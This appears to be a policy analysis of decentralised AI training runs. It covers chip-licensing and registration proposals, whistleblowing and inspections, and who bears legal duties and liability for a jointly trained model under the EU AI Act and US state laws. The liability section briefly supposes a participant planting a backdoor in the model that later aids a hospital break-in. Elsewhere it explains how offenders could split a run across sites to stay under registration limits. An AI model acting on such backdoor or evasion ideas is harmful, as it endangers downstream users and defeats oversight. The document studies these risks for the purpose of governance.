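Under a proposal for time-limited licences, a chip works normally only while it has a valid digital licence, which its owner has to renew regularly. In one design, a chip without a licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The authorities could use licences to stop even a run with no central operator, if they knew which chips were taking part.

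Today's chips don't have this feature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that advanced on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Political objections may be harder to overcome, because the countries that make chips, especially the United States, could switch off other countries' computers. Some proposals would therefore require several governments to agree. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which owners issue their own licences and inspectors only observe.

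A related idea is to let chips exchange data quickly only within an approved group. Rahman thinks this would directly block the communication that distributed training needs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports doubts about its long-term value. The doubts seem justified if the speed limit outside the group is high. One proposal would allow up to 1 GB per second, at which a Covenant-72B participant could send its 2 GB update for a whole round in two seconds.

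A registration limit based only on computing speed doesn't account for a site's memory, which determines how large a model it can hold. MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An owner would have to register on reaching either limit. To stay below both, an offender would have to train a smaller model or divide the model among sites, which wastes computing.

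In April 2026, MIRI wrote that this change would nearly double an offender's costs. Rahman's paper, published the following month, gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP run. In both analyses, the offender would use about five times as many sites, so investigators would have more people and purchases to notice. Most research workstations and single servers would stay exempt.

Covenant-72B's participants would not have been exempt, because eight processors of the generation they used exceed both limits, with about the speed of 18 H100s and 1,500 GB of memory. A consumer graphics card is far below both. MIRI's definition also covers smaller machines that are "networked to perform workloads together", so an open run on consumer cards could be a covered cluster as a whole, though it is much less clear who would have to register it.

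**Whistleblowers.** A secret run with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend them to unauthorised training. Such programmes can start without new hardware. They are less effective against foreign governments, whose employees they may not reach.

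**Inspections.** Between 2011 and 2022, the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year under their nuclear arms treaty. A single site could contain evidence about the rest of a training network. Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of suspected sites, because some training methods keep working when a few sites drop out.

Financial records could help reveal a large secret run, which requires a lot of spending on chips, buildings and staff. Banks already look for customers who break up large payments to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for similar patterns in purchases of computing equipment. This method works best against a private company in a market economy. In an open run, participants may have bought their machines years earlier for other work, so there might be no unusual purchase to find.

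### Secret runs and public runs

Most of these measures are designed to catch a single organisation that hides a training run. The run may be difficult to find, but once the authorities find it, they know whom to question. The organisation should have a complete transcript of the run, and its managers can stop the training.

A permissionless run has to advertise to attract participants. Covenant-72B's checkpoints and updates were public, so a regulator could have followed the run without satellites or inspectors. But it would have been difficult to stop the run, or to get anonymous participants in unknown countries to follow a rule.

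Registries could help here if organisers had to check that every participant used a registered chip. But participants would then need approval, at least indirectly, and the run would no longer be permissionless. A government could instead pressure the organisers or the companies that store the updates, but only while open runs still depend on such services.

A secret run shared by several organisations would be hard to find because nobody would announce it, each company's share could be small, and there might be no company that holds the full transcript. Shavit mentions that a government might force several companies to contribute chips. Whistleblowers are especially valuable here because each additional company adds people who know about the project.

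### How worried should governments be?

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret if the whole agreement it proposes were in force. Rahman also thinks a combination of measures would make such runs detectable again, but warns that no conventional intelligence tool would defeat a determined state by itself. The ratings in the table are no better than medium for states. MIRI's confidence therefore depends on an ambitious agreement that the United States and China would lead, and on both letting inspectors in.

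Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken oversight but not to make chips less important. A large run still needs just as many chips, even if they communicate less. The biggest companies can adopt the same methods and will probably stay ahead. The researchers therefore believe export controls will remain effective, and they suggest paying more attention to chip memory and to the connections inside each machine. Rahman's results also support the view that chips will stay important, since spreading a run out increases the number needed. However, export controls don't limit who can download the trained model.

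According to Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz considered fears about decentralized training overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for frontier models, so governments could monitor those companies' purchases even if the chips were in many places. The sites would still be large, and laying fibre-optic cables between them would be hard to hide. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

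The argument about ownership still looks strong for the most advanced models. The argument about cables looks weaker because Covenant-72B's participants used ordinary internet connections, though their run was far below the frontier. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might change this assessment, since it requires less communication. Two months later, INTELLECT-2 used outside participants for reinforcement learning.

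Other critics doubt that governments should regulate hardware at all. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller argues that AI is a general function of the world's computers and networks, not a separate technology. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises it, a government would therefore need total control over distributed computing to govern AI computing as a general capability. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller objects that many proposals are unworkable or concentrate too much power. Sara Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

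Mueller's objection is strongest for small runs and consumer hardware, where effective monitoring would require watching what people do on their own computers. It is less convincing for the largest runs, which still need huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. Monitoring may become less effective over time, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. As algorithms improve, a run small enough to escape notice will be able to produce a more capable model each year.

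## Who is legally responsible for a jointly trained model

An authority that finds a joint training run needs to know who is legally responsible for it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on large AI models. Each law places its duties mainly on one party, which the EU calls the provider and the three states call the frontier developer. A jointly trained model may have several candidates for that role, or none.

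In a hypothetical case, a foundation writes the training code and launches a run. Forty anonymous participants supply the computing, one company operates the validator that picks which contributions enter the model, and another company hosts the weights for anyone to download. The model has 500 billion parameters. The participants train on 40 trillion tokens, but the validator discards a quarter of their work. The participants perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, about 250 times Covenant-72B's total. The foundation takes in $20 million a year and the hosting company takes in $2 billion.

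| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the stricter duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
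| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the stricter duties | Publish a safety framework, disclose owners, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the stricter duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

### The provider under EU law

The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. The foundation is therefore the provider if it releases the model under its own name, even though the model was trained on other people's machines.

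Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when a consortium has a model developed, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be, depending on the case. A developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, so the hosting company isn't responsible. The guidelines are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out, and a court could disagree with them.

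Responsibility is much less clear if the foundation only publishes code and never releases a model. The validator's operator decides what enters the weights, so it looks like a coordinator, but it may never have put its name on anything. A participant who published the weights under their own name might become the model's provider despite having contributed only a fortieth of the work. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so the foundation could also argue that it isn't acting commercially. That argument would be hard to maintain if the foundation sold tokens whose value depended on the run.

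As provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the foundation would have to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It could test the finished model, but it couldn't secure 40 sets of machines whose owners it doesn't know. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and could take most of the foundation's yearly income.

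An open-source licence wouldn't remove these duties, because the exemption for open models doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption matters more for runs of today's size. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is above that threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it.

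The provider of an open model of Covenant-72B's size doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Organisers who host the data can summarise what they hosted, but not what participants may have added. The exemption applies only if the provider publishes the weights and doesn't charge for the model. A network that sells access and keeps the weights from everyone, as Pluralis plans to do, wouldn't qualify.

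### The developer under state law

California law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do so (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* contains the same wording. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the threshold matches one in a now-rescinded Biden-era executive order.

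The foundation initiated the training but owned none of the computers. It is the developer if "used" includes computing that others performed at its invitation. If the word covers only a person's own computing, the run has no developer, because each participant contributed about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

The Senate's engrossed text of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, avoids part of this problem. It covers anyone who trains or initiates the training of a frontier model using enough computing power. It doesn't specify that the person must have used that computing power themselves, so the foundation fits this definition more easily.

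New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A court might treat the foundation, the validator's operator and the participants as a single developer, because they all follow one protocol to produce one model. It might equally decide that strangers who respond to a payment program aren't acting in concert. Even if the group were the developer, an attorney general could identify only the foundation and the companies to sue. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person", so the question remains open there.

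The hosting company has no duties under any of the three laws. Making weights available for others to use or copy counts as deploying a model, but the duties apply to developers, and the host did not train the model.

Responsibility can become unclear again after release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have made clear that the original developer is not the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person modifies. That person would have become a frontier developer if they met the definition. The engrossed text lacks this clause, which would have settled a likely dispute over open models that anyone may fine-tune.

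### How the revenue test changes the answer

The stricter state duties apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The host and participants who only contribute computing aren't affiliates. With $20 million, the foundation is an ordinary frontier developer. It needs no safety framework in any of the three states and no audit in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act keeps the 2028 start date for audits.

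The foundation would still have to publish a short report with the model's release date, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But California's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. So do New York's, which rise to $3 million for repeated violations under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The foundation therefore would not be fined under either law for ignoring these duties.

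The result could change if the whole group were the developer. None of the three laws specifies whether a group's revenue includes everything its members earn. If it does, one rich participant, such as a cloud company with $5 billion in revenue, would make the group a large developer, which in New York has to name its main owners and three contacts. Large companies would then have good reason to stay out of open runs.

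California's legislature chose to spare smaller companies. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, it found that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford to train when it pays for its own computing. But in a joint run, the participants supply the computing, so a foundation with a tiny income could coordinate the training of a very large model.

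New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. One participant with a server in Manhattan might be enough, but the organisers of an anonymous run may not know whether they have one. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

### Counting discarded and repeated work

In the hypothetical case, whether any state law applies depends on what counts as training. Suppose the validator also repeats 5 per cent of all the work as a check.

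| Work counted | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions that entered the model | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Discarded contributions as well | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Repeated work as well | 1.26 × 10^26 | Yes |

The state laws cover a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They have no rule for computing used on contributions that the organisers discarded. The recitals of the EU's Act, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give more guidance. They count computing used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities. Under that wording, discarded contributions probably count, because the participants meant them to improve the model, but the validator's checks probably don't.

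The two methods the European Commission allows for estimating compute can also give different results. Applying 6ND to the accepted tokens gives the lowest figure in the table, while the hardware-based count gives the highest. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, but the highest figure is 40 per cent above the lowest.

Counting only accepted work makes more sense if compute is supposed to indicate what a model can do, since discarded updates don't change the model. Counting everything would also penalise careful organisers, because having two trainers do every job, as in Verde, would double the total without making the model more capable. But an inspector who measures chips or electricity sees all the work and can't tell which part the validator accepted.

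Someone must also certify the total computing used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload in processor-hours and that an independent auditor check the log. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Their design relies on each company keeping one database of all its computing, but in the hypothetical case the auditor would need records from 40 anonymous owners.

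A more practical certificate would cover only accepted work. If the updates are public, an auditor can count them and replay a random sample. The foundation or the validator's operator could pay for this, but neither should sign the result alone, because both may want the run to stay below a threshold. Such a certificate could show that a run had crossed the threshold, but not that it had stayed below it, since participants may have trained on more text than the organisers assigned.

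### Whether compute thresholds still make sense

Compute thresholds are also becoming less effective for companies that train alone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, some of the most capable models in the world aren't "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

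A compute threshold that misses leading models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would also miss an open joint run of that size. Open runs don't automatically benefit from better algorithms, though, because companies keep many of their methods secret.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation organisation METR who considers this "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the acceleration comes from efficiency. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

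Loss has a clear advantage for a joint model with public weights because anyone can measure it without knowing who took part or how much they computed. But a developer could lower the measured loss by training on the test text, and reinforcement learning can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect. The final loss is also unknown until training ends.

Compute is useful as a first filter because organisers can estimate it before a run begins. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The EU's threshold already works roughly as a first filter. A provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This is better than the fixed threshold in the state laws, which can't cover a capable model that took little compute to train.

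California may change which developers its law covers. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are difficult for an open training run unless its organisers fix the maximum number of tokens at the start and publish the training updates.

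### Bills that require an applicant

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

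None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

Approval before release works only if somebody applies for it and can hold the model back until the regulator decides. The foundation could apply, but its participants would already have the weights, so if the regulator refused, 40 anonymous people would each have to delete their copy. An approval rule for joint runs would therefore have to apply before training, when the organisers know the planned size but nobody can test the model. Evaluators inside the foundation's office could read the code and the validator's records but would learn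 little about what happened on the participants' machines.

### Who pays for harm

Ordinary liability still applies alongside safety laws. In an analysis of an earlier AI bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The rule has no compute or revenue threshold, so a victim could sue the foundation, the validator's operator, the host or a company that built a product on the model. The victim would have to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury.

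Suppose a participant planted a backdoor that later helped someone break into a hospital's computers. The participant would be most clearly at fault but might be impossible to find. The foundation might be liable if it had ignored a well-known precaution, such as limiting the size of updates. It would have a good defence if it had taken every reasonable precaution and the backdoor still went undetected. The hospital might then recover no damages, which is an argument for stricter liability like that proposed in the SAFE AI Act.

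A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, takes the opposite approach. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. This could encourage a company to adopt a protocol, but in a joint run it could leave a victim with no one to sue except an anonymous participant.

### Where lawmakers could place the duty

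A duty on chip suppliers would be hard to evade because there are few of them. They could refuse customers who fail to identify themselves. But in the hypothetical case, each participant would need only about 400 Nvidia H100 processors for six months, an unremarkable order for a data centre. A supplier that sells chips ordinarily cannot know what the owner does with them. Cloud companies know more, but they may see only one participant's share of the run. Suppliers can help find a run, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the resulting model.

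A company that hosts model weights can remove a file within minutes of an order, and a rule could require it to refuse very large models that lack a signed test result. Such a rule would at least give organisers a reason to commission tests. But hosts can't investigate every model that strangers upload, and strict liability might lead them to ban open models altogether. Removing a file also doesn't affect copies that participants already have.

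Coordinators have the strongest connection to the training. They choose the data, write the rules and can arrange tests, and the EU's guidelines already treat them as the usual provider. If held liable, they might move abroad or hand their functions to a blockchain program, like the "headless" subnets planned for Bittensor. A law could reduce this risk by defining a coordinator as anyone who can change the training code, select contributions or control the payments. In the invented case, that would cover both the foundation and the validator's operator, whatever they called themselves. The law could also require coordinators to carry insurance, since a foundation with few assets can't compensate many victims.

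If nobody has such control, the deployer may be the only party left to hold responsible. A company that offers a product based on the model has customers, income and usually an address, and it can test the model for that use without knowing who trained it. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Lawmakers could extend this rule to models whose provider nobody can identify. Small companies would struggle to test for backdoors, so they would need to share audits or choose models that somebody else has vouched for. The rule wouldn't cover someone who downloads the weights and uses them privately to do harm.
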